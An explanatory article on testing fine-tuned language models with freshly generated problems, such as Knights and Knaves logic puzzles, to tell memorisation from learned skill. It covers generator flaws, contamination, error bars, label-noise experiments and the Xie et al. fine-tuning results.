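# Testing fine-tuned language models on freshly sampled data: generalisation versus memorisation

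## What the test is and how it is carried out

Researchers test a fine-tuned language model on freshly sampled data to find out whether it learned a skill or only memorised its training examples. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The test can be used when researchers know the rule that produced those examples, usually because a computer program wrote them. They use the same program to write new examples, then compare the model's scores on the new and old ones.

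*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample logic puzzle from a library of programs that can write any number of such problems. In the puzzle, everyone on an island is either a sage, who always tells the truth, or a fool, who always lies. Zoey says that Riley is a fool. Riley says that Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool who had made a true claim, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool, which makes Zoey's claim false and Riley a sage. Riley's claim is then true, as a sage's must be.

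Suppose two models are each fine-tuned on 200 puzzles of this kind. The first has memorised the answers to those 200 and guesses at random on any other puzzle. The second works through the cases as above. Both answer every training puzzle correctly, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. On new puzzles, the second model is still right every time, while the first is right only about 25% of the time, because two people with two possible roles each give four possible answers.

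Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in large language models, make the same distinction between a model that has stored many input-output pairs and one that has learned the underlying algorithm. Their behavioural standard for having learned the algorithm is that the model gives the correct output on every input, or on a selected sample if there are too many inputs to try. Fresh sampling provides that sample. Real models seldom match either description, and fine-tuning on puzzles like these can produce both stored answers and real skill.

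### Terms

The two relevant kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In SFT, the trainer supplies prompts with responses, which may be bare answers or full worked solutions, and adjusts the model to reproduce those responses. In RLVR, the model writes its own response and a program checks the final answer against a reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the training as driven by the resulting right-or-wrong signal.

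Either kind can take its problems from a *generative process*, which is a known rule or program that produces problems with their correct answers and gives each problem a definite probability. A *sampler* is a way of drawing from the space of problems, and two samplers can cover the same space with different probabilities. For example, the Reasoning Gym generator for complex-number arithmetic picks addition and subtraction with probability 0.4 each by default, and multiplication and division with probability 0.1 each. Setting all four probabilities to 0.25 would not change which problems are possible. But a model that could do everything except divide would score 90% with the default probabilities and 75% with equal ones, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sampler.

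*Training samples* are the examples used in fine-tuning. *Fresh samples* are new examples that come independently from the same generative process and play no part in training. *Fresh-sample accuracy* is the share of them that the model answers correctly, and

generalisation gap = training accuracy − fresh-sample accuracy.

The storing model in the example has a gap of 75 percentage points, and the solving model has a gap of zero. A model that learned nothing and guesses on both sets also has a gap of zero, so the gap is only informative alongside the accuracies.

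### Fresh samples, altered problems and changed rules

This test is easy to confuse with two similar ones. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used versions of all three tests on the same family of puzzles, under its traditional name, Knights and Knaves.

A fresh-sample test uses an entirely new puzzle, with different people and claims, drawn under the same rule and probabilities. Xie and colleagues set aside 100 such puzzles for each group size from two to eight people.

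A *perturbation test* takes a known puzzle, usually one from the training set, alters it slightly and recomputes the answer. Changing "or" to "and" in Riley's claim, for example, reverses the solution, so that Zoey is the sage and Riley the fool. A model that recalls the old answer because the puzzle looks familiar gets both people wrong. Xie and colleagues replace either one person's entire claim or a single elementary part of it, and look for a replacement that leaves exactly one solution, different from the original. For two-person puzzles, changing a single part achieved this in only 76% of the training set. Because the altered puzzles are made to resemble training samples, they do not follow the sampler's probabilities. A poor score on them is therefore evidence about the model's reliance on resemblance rather than an estimate of its accuracy on puzzles drawn from the sampler.

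The third test changes the rule itself, for instance by making sages lie and fools tell the truth. If Zoey and Riley make their original statements under the new rule, no assignment of roles is consistent, so the tester cannot simply reuse old puzzles with a new preamble. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping the two role names and leaving the underlying logic unchanged. A model that fails this kind of test may still have fully mastered the original rule.

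### The procedure

The work begins with two programs: a generator that writes problems, and a solver that finds the answer from the finished problem alone. In the Knights and Knaves study the generator takes a random seed, a number of people and a limit on how complicated each claim may be. It then picks a type of claim for each person in turn: that someone lies, that someone tells the truth, or a combination of such statements through "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". The solver tries every assignment of roles and counts those that make the following formula true, where Bᵢ stands for "person i tells the truth" and Sᵢ for that person's claim:

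(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

For Zoey and Riley, the formula is (Z ⇔ not R) ∧ (R ⇔ (Z or R)), and of the four assignments only "Z false, R true" satisfies it. Eight people give 256 assignments, which a computer checks instantly. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleClone*, add a safeguard for generators modelled on existing puzzles. They encoded 86 puzzles by hand as templates, and made variants from a template only after it had regenerated its original puzzle and produced the known answer.

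Next the tester fixes the settings that determine how likely each problem is to be drawn: the types of claim, ranges of numbers, mix of difficulty levels, wordings, and any filter that discards unsuitable problems. The training and test sets must both use these settings. The tester draws the training set first, then the test set with new random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and reusing the same seed would reproduce the same problems. Even with new seeds, the two sets can still share some problems by chance.

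How often that happens varies widely. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) reports a harmless amount of overlap for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Ignoring the player's position, 19 of the 50,000 held-out puzzles exactly repeated one of the 450,000 training puzzles. The overlap is much larger in bAbI, a collection of short generated stories with questions. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that 23.2% of the test items for one bAbI task were in the training set. For another task the figure was 80.2%, counting only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, so a lookup table could have scored at least 80% on that task without reasoning. In the two-person puzzles, if a fraction d of the test repeats training problems, the storing model scores d + (1 − d)/4, which is 25% without duplicates and 40% when d is 0.2.

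The next step is therefore to remove duplicates by comparing the logic of the problems. The puzzle about Zoey and Riley is still the same puzzle if their names change or their claims swap order. Xiong and colleagues compared the underlying specifications, ignoring names and the order of values, and cut 86,000 generated puzzles to 83,657. Comparing identifiers is not enough, because problems with different identifiers can have the same text. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which concerns the translation of problems into formal code, the training and test data shared no problem identifiers, yet 31.4% of the test rows had exactly the same problem text as a training row. The duplicates hardly affected the score in this case, which was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on rows with unseen text.

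Text matching misses reworded problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for reworded equivalents of benchmark problems, then ran standard cleaning methods on the pairs they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Whoever owns the generator can find rewordings more easily, because they have the abstract form of every problem. However, Xiong and colleagues found duplicates mostly among the easier puzzles, where there is less room for variation, so deleting them from the test set alone makes it slightly harder than the generator's normal output. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* deals with this by reporting the score both with and without the duplicates.

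The training and test sets also need to match in difficulty, or a harder test set will produce a gap in scores that is unrelated to memorisation. Xiong and colleagues scored difficulty by the number of unknowns and constraints, the length of the text and the size of the value ranges. They sorted the variants of each template into normal and hard, then split each group at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing.

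The last step is to score the model on both sets before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompt, settings and checker. The two "before" scores should agree within sampling error. If they do not, the sets differ in difficulty or the model had already seen some of the problems. The "before" score on fresh samples is also needed to separate what fine-tuning added from what the model could already do. In the PuzzleClone experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, went from 14.5% to 66.0% on the held-out puzzles after RLVR. Qwen3-8B, a later model of similar size, scored 65.5% on the same puzzles without that training, so a final score alone does not show how much RLVR added.

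### Where generators go wrong

The most basic fault is a small problem space, which can leave too few new problems to draw. Xie and colleagues used only 200 two-person training puzzles, against 1,000 for every larger group size, because few distinct two-person puzzles exist; they estimate about 10²⁴ for eight people. Xiong and colleagues ran one template 100,000 times under a narrow setting and got only about 3,300 different puzzles. Generated problems almost never repeat in a large space, but they do in a small one, so Stojanovski and colleagues overstate the case when they say that procedural generation removes worries about memorisation because no two instances are identical. The only way to know whether a space is large enough is to count the distinct problems it contains.

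Wrong reference answers do subtler damage. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, used language models to flag suspicious problems in existing collections and had people check them. These checks confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine generators of SynLogic, another collection of logic problems. One SynLogic generator makes futoshiki puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid so that each number appears once per row and column and all the printed "less than" and "greater than" signs hold. The generator fills the grid first, then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, the stored answer satisfies all of them with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Checking the first batch with an independent solver would have exposed this. Sileo and colleagues do not present their counts as a ranking, because they had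 corrected their own collection throughout its development but examined the others afterwards and not blind.

Such faults are dangerous for this test because they usually affect both sets alike, so the generalisation gap does not show them. The audit also found a Reasoning Gym task whose checker gives full marks to any answer that is not empty. A model that wrote nonsense would score 100% on both the training samples and the fresh ones, which would look like perfect generalisation. When label errors follow a pattern, a model can learn that pattern in training and be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

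Such errors also arise outside the generator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty rewards in RLVR, traces them to wrong reference labels, the step that extracts the answer from the model's text, and the checker itself, among other sources. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a mathematical checker that rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up, because its error tolerance grew with the size of the number.

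Filtering changes the distribution, often unintentionally. Xie and colleagues keep only puzzles with exactly one solution, and about 30% of randomly generated eight-person puzzles pass. The probabilities written into the generator no longer describe the puzzles that remain. Xiong and colleagues report the same effect when they filter for solvability. Complicated random constraints are more likely to contradict each other, so hard puzzles are removed more often and most of those left are easy. They recommend choosing a solution first, where possible, and building the constraints around it, which avoids unsolvable puzzles. Requiring a unique solution can also give the model a clue. If two people make mirror-image claims and the puzzle has only one solution, they must have the same role, and a model can exploit that without examining the claims. The test remains valid if the same filter applies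 to both sets, but the result then holds for the filtered process.

A fixed prompt template causes a similar narrowing. If every puzzle has the same opening sentence and the same phrasing for its claims, a model can come to depend on that wording, and fresh samples that share it will not reveal the dependence. Xie and colleagues choose at random among 18 ways of introducing a claim and vary the names. Keeping a few templates out of training and scoring the model on them separately would go further, because it would measure the dependence directly.

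### Generators for both training and testing

Until recently, a research group that wanted to run this test had to write its own generator. Reasoning Gym (2025) provides more than 100 generators, in fields from algebra to graph problems and games, each with a program that checks answers. Its settings control difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph), structure (such as the depth of a proof) and style (such as variable names). Its developers used the same generators to run RLVR and to evaluate released models. In one experiment, they ran a fresh-sample test by training a model to spell words backwards and then scoring it on 500 held-out examples of all lengths. Most of their other experiments measure transfer between tasks, by training on some tasks and testing on different ones. A model could do badly on these even if it had no generalisation gap on the tasks it trained on.

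*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) has fewer generators than Reasoning Gym, but each covers more. Its first version had 28 families of tasks. Reasoning Gym includes particular planning puzzles such as Sokoban, whereas Reasoning Core generates both the planning domain and the problem, and uses established external solvers to find the answers. It also limits how often any one answer can occur in a batch, so that a model gains little by always giving the most common one. The later version by Sileo and colleagues has 50 generators. Each takes a seed and a difficulty level and returns a prompt, a reference answer and a scoring function. The same interface supplies SFT examples, RLVR rewards and test problems, and can also run the Reasoning Gym and SynLogic tasks.

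Drawing new problems on demand avoids the risk that a published test file will end up in training data, which exists even when a program generated the file. ZebraLogic is a published set of generated logic-grid puzzles, and Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of its test set, word for word, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. Puzzles generated from new seeds could not have been copied from the published file. The generator must stay the same, however, because a repaired bug or a new default setting makes it a different sampler. For their own experiments, Sileo and colleagues record each generator's version, a fingerprint of its behaviour and the exact samples, so that later users can tell whether a new draw still comes from the process that produced the training data.

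## What accuracy on fresh samples proves, and how precisely

A score on fresh samples estimates what the model would score over the whole generative process, with every possible problem counted according to its probability. This quantity is the model's *expected accuracy*. If p(x) is the probability that the process produces problem x, and a(x) is the probability that the model answers x correctly, then

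expected accuracy = Σ p(x) · a(x),

where the sum runs over all problems. For eight-person puzzles it has more than 10²³ terms, so nobody can compute it directly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, treats the task as the ordinary statistical one of estimating an average from a sample.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. The probability that a fully trained model solves one newly drawn problem is, by definition, the sum above. The average over n such problems has the same expected value, whatever the model is like inside. This holds only if the model does not depend on the sample. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, a trained model depends on its training examples, so its error on them is in general a biased estimate. For the storing model of the previous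 section, the bias is 75 percentage points.

For most evaluations of language models, the population that the questions came from has to be assumed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". A generator makes this assumption unnecessary, because its program defines the population and the probability of each problem in it.

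### A random split and a new draw

Suppose the generator writes 1,100 puzzles in one run and the tester sets aside 100 at random. These 100 are statistically as good as new ones, because all 1,100 were independent draws from the same process and the random choice did not depend on their content. The 100 therefore have the same distribution as 100 puzzles written next year and are equally independent of the other 1,000.

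The practical advantages of a new draw are that it cannot have leaked into the training data, as ZebraLogic's published file did, and that it can be as large as the tester's budget allows. Researchers also tend to reuse a stored file, which gradually makes it less independent of the models they select. Suppose a researcher scores 20 versions of a model on the same 100 puzzles and reports the best result. If all 20 have an expected accuracy of 52% and their errors are independent, the best score will average about 61%, even though no version was trained on the puzzles, because the researcher used the same scores to choose the model.

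*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to reuse a test set safely, and notes that the only known safe approach before then was to collect a new one whenever a decision depended on earlier results. That is expensive with hand-labelled data. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), T successive models need

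T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

test examples in total if all T scores are to lie within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ. For 20 models, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 670,000 examples, or 33,000 for each model. A generator can write them in minutes, though the models still have to answer them.

Reusing a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could repeatedly check their progress on one test set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set. A score on an old held-out file therefore still has some value, but drawing a new sample takes little effort and removes the concern about reuse.

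### What a lookup table would score

The simplest rival explanation for a good score is pure lookup, as in the storing model. The formula for that model's score on two-person puzzles extends to any generative process. If c is the chance that a fresh problem was among the training samples, and g the chance that a guess is right, the expected accuracy of the lookup table is

c + (1 − c) · g.

About 3 × 10²³ of the roughly 10²⁴ eight-person truth-teller puzzles have a unique solution. If these were all equally likely, 1,000 training puzzles would give c = 1,000 / (3 × 10²³), or about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The model must name all eight roles correctly, so a uniform guess is right with probability 1/256. The table would therefore score 0.39%, almost entirely by guessing.

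The puzzles are not equally likely, because the generator chooses among seven types of claim with equal probability, so a particular simple claim ("Zoey is lying") appears far more often than a particular complicated one. This makes repeats more common, but they are still too rare to matter. No claim has a probability much above 1 in 50, so no eight-person puzzle has a probability much above 1 in 50⁸ before filtering. The filter discards about 70% of puzzles, but even after allowing for this, 1,000 training puzzles cover less than one ten-billionth of the total probability. If the table could also match puzzles whose speakers appear in a different order, the chance of a match would rise by a factor of at most 8! = 40,320, and c would still be below 1 in 100,000.

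When the space of possible problems is small, a model can score well on fresh samples by memorisation alone. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) uses addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 113² = 12,769 problems, and half of them go into the training set. A lookup table of the training set, with random guesses for all other problems, would score 50.4% on new draws from the full space, because about half the draws would be repeats. Liu and Lu avoid this by testing only on problems outside the training set, where the same table would score 0.9%.

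Charton and Kempe used a larger problem space instead. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), they multiply two integers modulo 67. Each integer is between 1 and 1 million, so there are 10¹² possible pairs. They report that some 500,000 pairs occurred twice in about a billion draws, which agrees with the standard estimate of n²/(2M) repeats for n draws from M equally likely problems. A table of those billion examples would contain only about one in 1,000 fresh problems.

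When problems have unequal probabilities, the size of the space can mislead. A fresh problem is x with probability p(x), and x was among n independent training draws with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ, so on average over training sets

c = Σ p(x) · [1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ].

A generator might pick one of 100 short problems half the time and one of a trillion long problems the other half. After 1,000 training draws, nearly all the short problems are in the table and almost none of the long ones, so c is about 0.5 despite the trillion possibilities. Counting distinct problems is therefore enough only when no small group of them accounts for much of the probability.

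The guessing rate needs the same care, because the best guessing strategy is to always give the most common answer. In multiplication modulo 67, the answer 0 is nearly twice as frequent as any other. Some of Charton and Kempe's models answered 0 every time and scored about 3%, against 1.5% for uniform guessing. The imbalance is larger in their other integer task, finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers. Two random integers have a GCD of 1 about 61% of the time, so a model that always answers 1 scores about 61%. Charton and Kempe therefore test on 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100 and count how many of the 100 values the model gets right.

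### The margin of error

Each fresh sample is a single right-or-wrong trial. If the model's score on n of them is â, the standard error, which measures how far such a score typically falls from the expected accuracy, is

√(â(1 − â) / n),

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 52% accuracy, 100 test puzzles give a standard error of 5.0 points and an interval from about 42% to 62%. With 10,000 puzzles the interval runs from 51% to 53%. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many puzzles. These figures rely on an approximation that improves as n grows. A bound that holds at any sample size, due to Hoeffding, is slightly more demanding: for 95% confidence that the true error rate isn't more than one point worse than the measured one, Dive into Deep Learning arrives at about 15,000 examples.

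On small test sets the usual 95% interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works near 0% and 100%. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

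Both the training score and the fresh score can add sampling error to the generalisation gap. If the tester scores the model on every training sample, the training accuracy is exact and only the fresh score is uncertain. But Xie and colleagues scored GPT-4o-mini on only 100 of its training puzzles because of the cost. When both scores come from samples, the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of their squared standard errors. With 80% on 100 training samples and 70% on 100 fresh ones, the gap is 10 points with a margin of about 12, so there may be no real gap. With 10,000 of each, the margin would be 1.2 points.

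A comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning can be more precise, because both versions can answer the same fresh problems. Miller recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's on each problem, which removes the variation caused by some problems being harder for both versions. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Without pairing, a small difference is weak evidence of a real change. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

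Many models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same problem differently each time. Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question, which helps when the number of questions is fixed. A tester who can generate problems should normally use those extra answers on new problems instead, because this reduces the error from both the model's randomness and the choice of problems. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an accuracy estimate from four answers to each of 250 problems has twice the variance of one from single answers to 1,000 problems.

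The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, which is false if the generator produces ten questions about the same story. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. If a generator picks one of 86 templates at random for each problem, the problems are independent draws from that process and the simple formula is correct. But the formula would give far too small a standard error for accuracy on an 87th template.

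None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. A large test set can give a precise estimate of one trained model's accuracy but little information about the training method. Charton and Kempe trained 25 models on modular multiplication, each with 50 million distinct examples and the same settings. Seven reached 99% accuracy, while the average was 59.5%. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported either a complete success or a partial failure, with a tiny margin of error in both cases.

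### Wrong labels and the accuracy ceiling

A tester who controls the generator can also add errors on purpose. Suppose each problem has a yes-or-no answer, and a program flips 10% of the answers at random in both the training and test sets. A model that follows the true rule perfectly then scores 90% on both sets, because it disagrees with every flipped answer. No model can be expected to do better on fresh samples labelled this way, since nothing in a problem shows whether its answer was flipped. The same limit applies on the training set unless the model has learned the particular flips. A training score clearly above 90% is therefore a sign of memorisation, meaning here that the model reproduces wrong answers it could only have got from the training samples.

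The excess of training accuracy over the 90% ceiling gives a minimum for how much the model has memorised. A model with 97% training accuracy has matched at least seven in ten of the wrong answers, even if it got every correct one right. But a score of 90% or less does not rule out memorisation, because the model may have stored some wrong answers while missing some correct ones. Scoring the flipped examples separately is better, and the tester can do this because the program recorded them. This also removes the effect of chance variation in the number of flips, which for 1,000 examples is about one percentage point either way. The argument depends on the errors being random. If they follow a pattern, a model can learn the pattern and exceed the ceiling on fresh samples too.

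In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on four-digit addition. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on 40,000 sums. For 5% of these, they gave a wrong total in which every digit differed from the true one. They scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the true digit on almost all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct totals. After step 5,000, it began to give the false digits instead. By the end, it gave the false digit on almost all the corrupted sums and the true digit on almost all the clean sums, both in training and held out.

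The training score rose from about 95%, the most a model can score by following the rule, to nearly 100%. Accuracy on held-out sums was near its maximum both before and after the model stored some 2,000 false answers, so it did not reveal the change. Models do not always learn the rule before they store false answers. Liu and Lu trained simpler networks on modular addition and found that they fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones at the very start of training. Their smaller networks often gave the true answer to mislabelled problems, whereas the larger ones fitted the errors and still generalised.

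### Training on samples that are always new

Storage of this kind raises the question of whether repeated training on the same examples makes a model worse on fresh ones. The generalisation gap does not answer it. The classical analysis writes

test error = training error + (test error − training error),

where the bracket is the generalisation gap. Modern networks often reach a training error of zero, and then the gap simply equals the test error and explains nothing about it.

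Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed a different comparison. Train one network in the usual way, going over a fixed training set many times. Train a second one identically, for the same number of steps, but give it new samples at every step. Then

test error = test error of the always-new network + (test error − test error of the always-new network).

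The bracketed term is the bootstrap error, named after a statistical method that also replaces new samples with reused ones. It measures how much error reusing data adds, and its calculation doesn't involve training scores.

Their experiments used image classifiers, and training one only on new pictures took far more than the standard CIFAR-10 collection contains. They therefore generated 6 million similar pictures with a generative model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. One network trained on 50,000 pictures 100 times each, and the other on 5 million once each. They compared the two by soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network assigns to the correct label, and stopped both when the training error of the network reusing pictures fell to 1%. Otherwise, the network given new pictures would have kept improving after the other had fitted its training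 set. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the final soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. A second experiment, on real photographs of dogs and birds, also gave similar results for the two kinds of training, but it only approximated training on new pictures because the 155,000 available photographs had to be repeated up to eight times.

A large generalisation gap can therefore coexist with almost no harm from reusing training samples. If a model scored 100% on its training samples and 80% on fresh ones, and a counterpart trained on new samples at every step scored 81%, the gap would be 20 points, but reuse would have lowered accuracy by only one point. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reuse did more harm with smaller training sets and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the pictures), and that the harm was large in a simple linear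 regression with 20 training examples. A generator makes the same comparison easy to run for language models, since it can supply new samples at every step.

Later results show that reusing training examples can even help. Charton and Kempe trained small transformers to compute greatest common divisors (GCDs), using about a billion examples per model. Models that saw 25 million distinct pairs, each repeated 42 times on average, got 62 of the 100 GCD values right, against 27 for models that always saw new pairs. Too much repetition hurt, and models with only 1 million distinct pairs stopped improving at 21. In modular multiplication, none of the 30 models trained only on new examples learned the task. The bootstrap error is negative in these cases, meaning that the networks did better on fresh problems because they had seen old ones repeatedly.

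Something similar happens in supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that 128 passes over 400 solutions beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The gains levelled off once the model could predict nearly every word of its training solutions. Part of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers, 89% after 32 passes compared with 24% after one. The benchmarks were also not fresh samples of the training data. Even so, the result is evidence against treating memorisation as a sign that a model has failed to generalise.

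### What a high score rules out

A high score on fresh samples from a large space refutes pure lookup, even with few samples. On eight-person puzzles, a lookup table that guesses uniformly when it has no stored answer has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting at least five right out of 100. One fine-tuned model in the study by Xie and colleagues got 52 right, which the lookup table would have less than a 1 in 10⁹⁶ chance of doing. The wide margin of error at 100 puzzles doesn't affect this conclusion, because both ends of the interval are far above the 0.39% expected from guessing.

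Showing that the model has the reasoning procedure is much harder, because a procedure must work on every problem, while the score is an average weighted by how often the sampler produces each problem. If a model answers all 10,000 fresh samples correctly, the Wilson interval still includes error rates up to almost 0.04%. If the model fails on one family of puzzles that makes up 0.01% of the sampler's output, a test of that size has a 37% chance of containing no such puzzle. That family would have 3 × 10¹⁹ members if all eight-person puzzles were equally likely. Deliberately sampling rare families, as Charton and Kempe do with large GCDs, finds such failures much sooner. However, if a model relies on a shortcut that works on every puzzle the sampler can produce, more samples from the same sampler would not expose it.

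A high score also does not show that the model has stored no examples. Suppose a model with a perfect procedure also has a complete table of its training answers. The table does not change its expected accuracy on fresh samples, because the model uses it only when a training problem recurs, and the procedure would give the same answer. If some of the stored answers are wrong, the score falls by at most c, the probability that a fresh problem was in the training set, which is too small to detect when the space of problems is large. Finding stored examples requires going back to the training samples, for instance by planting wrong labels, altering known problems or measuring in bits how much the model retains about the samples.

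A low score does not prove that the network failed to learn the rule. Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition problems, 80% of which had wrong answers, and the networks did poorly on clean test problems. The rule for modular addition leaves a regular wave pattern in a network's weights. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, the networks answered the test problems almost perfectly.

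## Fine-tuning on logic puzzles: stored answers and learned skill together

In their study of Knights and Knaves puzzles, Xie and colleagues found both stored answers and learned skill in the same fine-tuned models. They used Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They trained a separate copy of each model for every puzzle size from two to eight people, usually on 1,000 puzzles, and tested it on fresh ones. They trained Llama3-8B for 50 passes over its training set, but GPT-4o-mini for only five, to limit the cost. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of the two-person test puzzles, 42% of the three-person ones and 1% of the eight-person ones.

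In one version of the training, each example gave only the puzzle and the final list of roles. In the other, worked steps came before the answer. A program wrote these steps by imitating how people solve such puzzles. It assumes a role for one person, checks the claims for a contradiction, moves on to the next person, and goes back to change an earlier assumption when it gets stuck. Training on answers alone seems more likely to make the model store answers than learn to solve the puzzles, because it shows the model no method and the model must name every role without writing out any reasoning.

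Both models learned their training puzzles well, at least at sizes such as three and five people. GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% with either version, while Llama3-8B struggled with the worked steps, probably because it is the weaker model.

### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation by combining training accuracy with a perturbation test. Of the training puzzles that a model solves in their original form, the share that it also solves in altered form is the consistency ratio. The memorisation score, which they call LiMem, is

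LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and also solves the altered versions of 36 of those 90. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 36/90 = 0.4, and its LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. This is the share of the 100 puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that can hardly do the task can also get one. If a model solves only five of the 100 puzzles, and four of those five in altered form too, its LiMem is 0.01.

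On eight-person training puzzles, the fine-tuned models had a LiMem of about 50%. LiMem was lower on easier puzzles, and generally lower for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama3-8B.

LiMem was higher when Xie and colleagues changed one person's claim than when they changed only the wording, by using unusual names, reordering the statements or renaming the roles, for example to "saint" and "sinner". They take this as a sign that the models understand language well enough to handle rewording. But rewording leaves the solution unchanged, so a model can also pass by matching the puzzle to the original and repeating its stored answer. Changing a claim tests recall better because it also changes the solution.

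Accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. For Llama3-8B, this gave a LiMem of about 80%. Despite its size, this figure is among the weakest evidence of memorisation in the study. Swapping the definitions reverses every role in the correct answer, so a model that recalls the old answer gets every role wrong. A model that reasons perfectly but keeps the usual meaning of "knight" gives the same wrong answer. Xie and colleagues suspect the models are biased towards seeing knights as truthful, and they rely mainly on the other alterations.

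### Evidence of learned skill

Accuracy on fresh puzzles rose during training. Training on almost any puzzle size also raised accuracy on almost every other size, with larger gains on puzzles of up to six people. Stored answers to three-person puzzles cannot help with five-person ones, so the models must have learned something more general.

Part of what Llama3-8B learned may have been how to present an answer. Before training, it solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, although guessing all three roles at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. It was probably failing to give complete answers in the expected form, which almost any fine-tuning would correct. This would explain less of GPT-4o-mini's improvement, because that model began well above chance on the smaller puzzles.

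In a larger run, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only. It then solved 52% of fresh eight-person puzzles, far more than a lookup table could, and about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles, which were not in its training set. Worked steps generally raised accuracy further, though on two-person puzzles the model sometimes repeated assumptions in a loop and never reached an answer. Training on 10,000 puzzles gave much better results than training on 1,000, but the larger run also used ten times as many training examples, counting repeats, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more varied puzzles from that of more training.

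Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers. For each puzzle they picked a random number of people, from one up to the whole group, and reversed those people's roles. Llama3-8B still improved on fresh puzzles when every training answer was wrong in this way. Recalling whole answers cannot explain that improvement, and the researchers suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still correct.

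That explanation has a problem. If the number of wrong roles in a five-person answer is equally likely to be anything from one to five, the average is three. The most common answer is then the complete reversal of the truth, which appears 20% of the time, while the true answer never appears. A model that learned these answers well would therefore tend to give reversed answers. This fits the result for GPT-4o-mini, which did not improve when all its five-person training answers were wrong, and became worse at smaller puzzles. It did improve when no more than half the answers were wrong, in which case the true answer is by far the most common.

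The gain for Llama3-8B is harder to explain. One untested explanation is that reversed answers still reflect the puzzle's logic, and that the correctly solved example in the test prompt showed the model which way round to apply it.

Errors in the worked steps did less damage. GPT-4o-mini improved even when every training example had its steps in random order or had one step copied from a different puzzle. Both errors slowed learning and lowered accuracy compared with correct steps, and shuffling did more harm. The final answers in these examples were correct, so the model could have learned from those.

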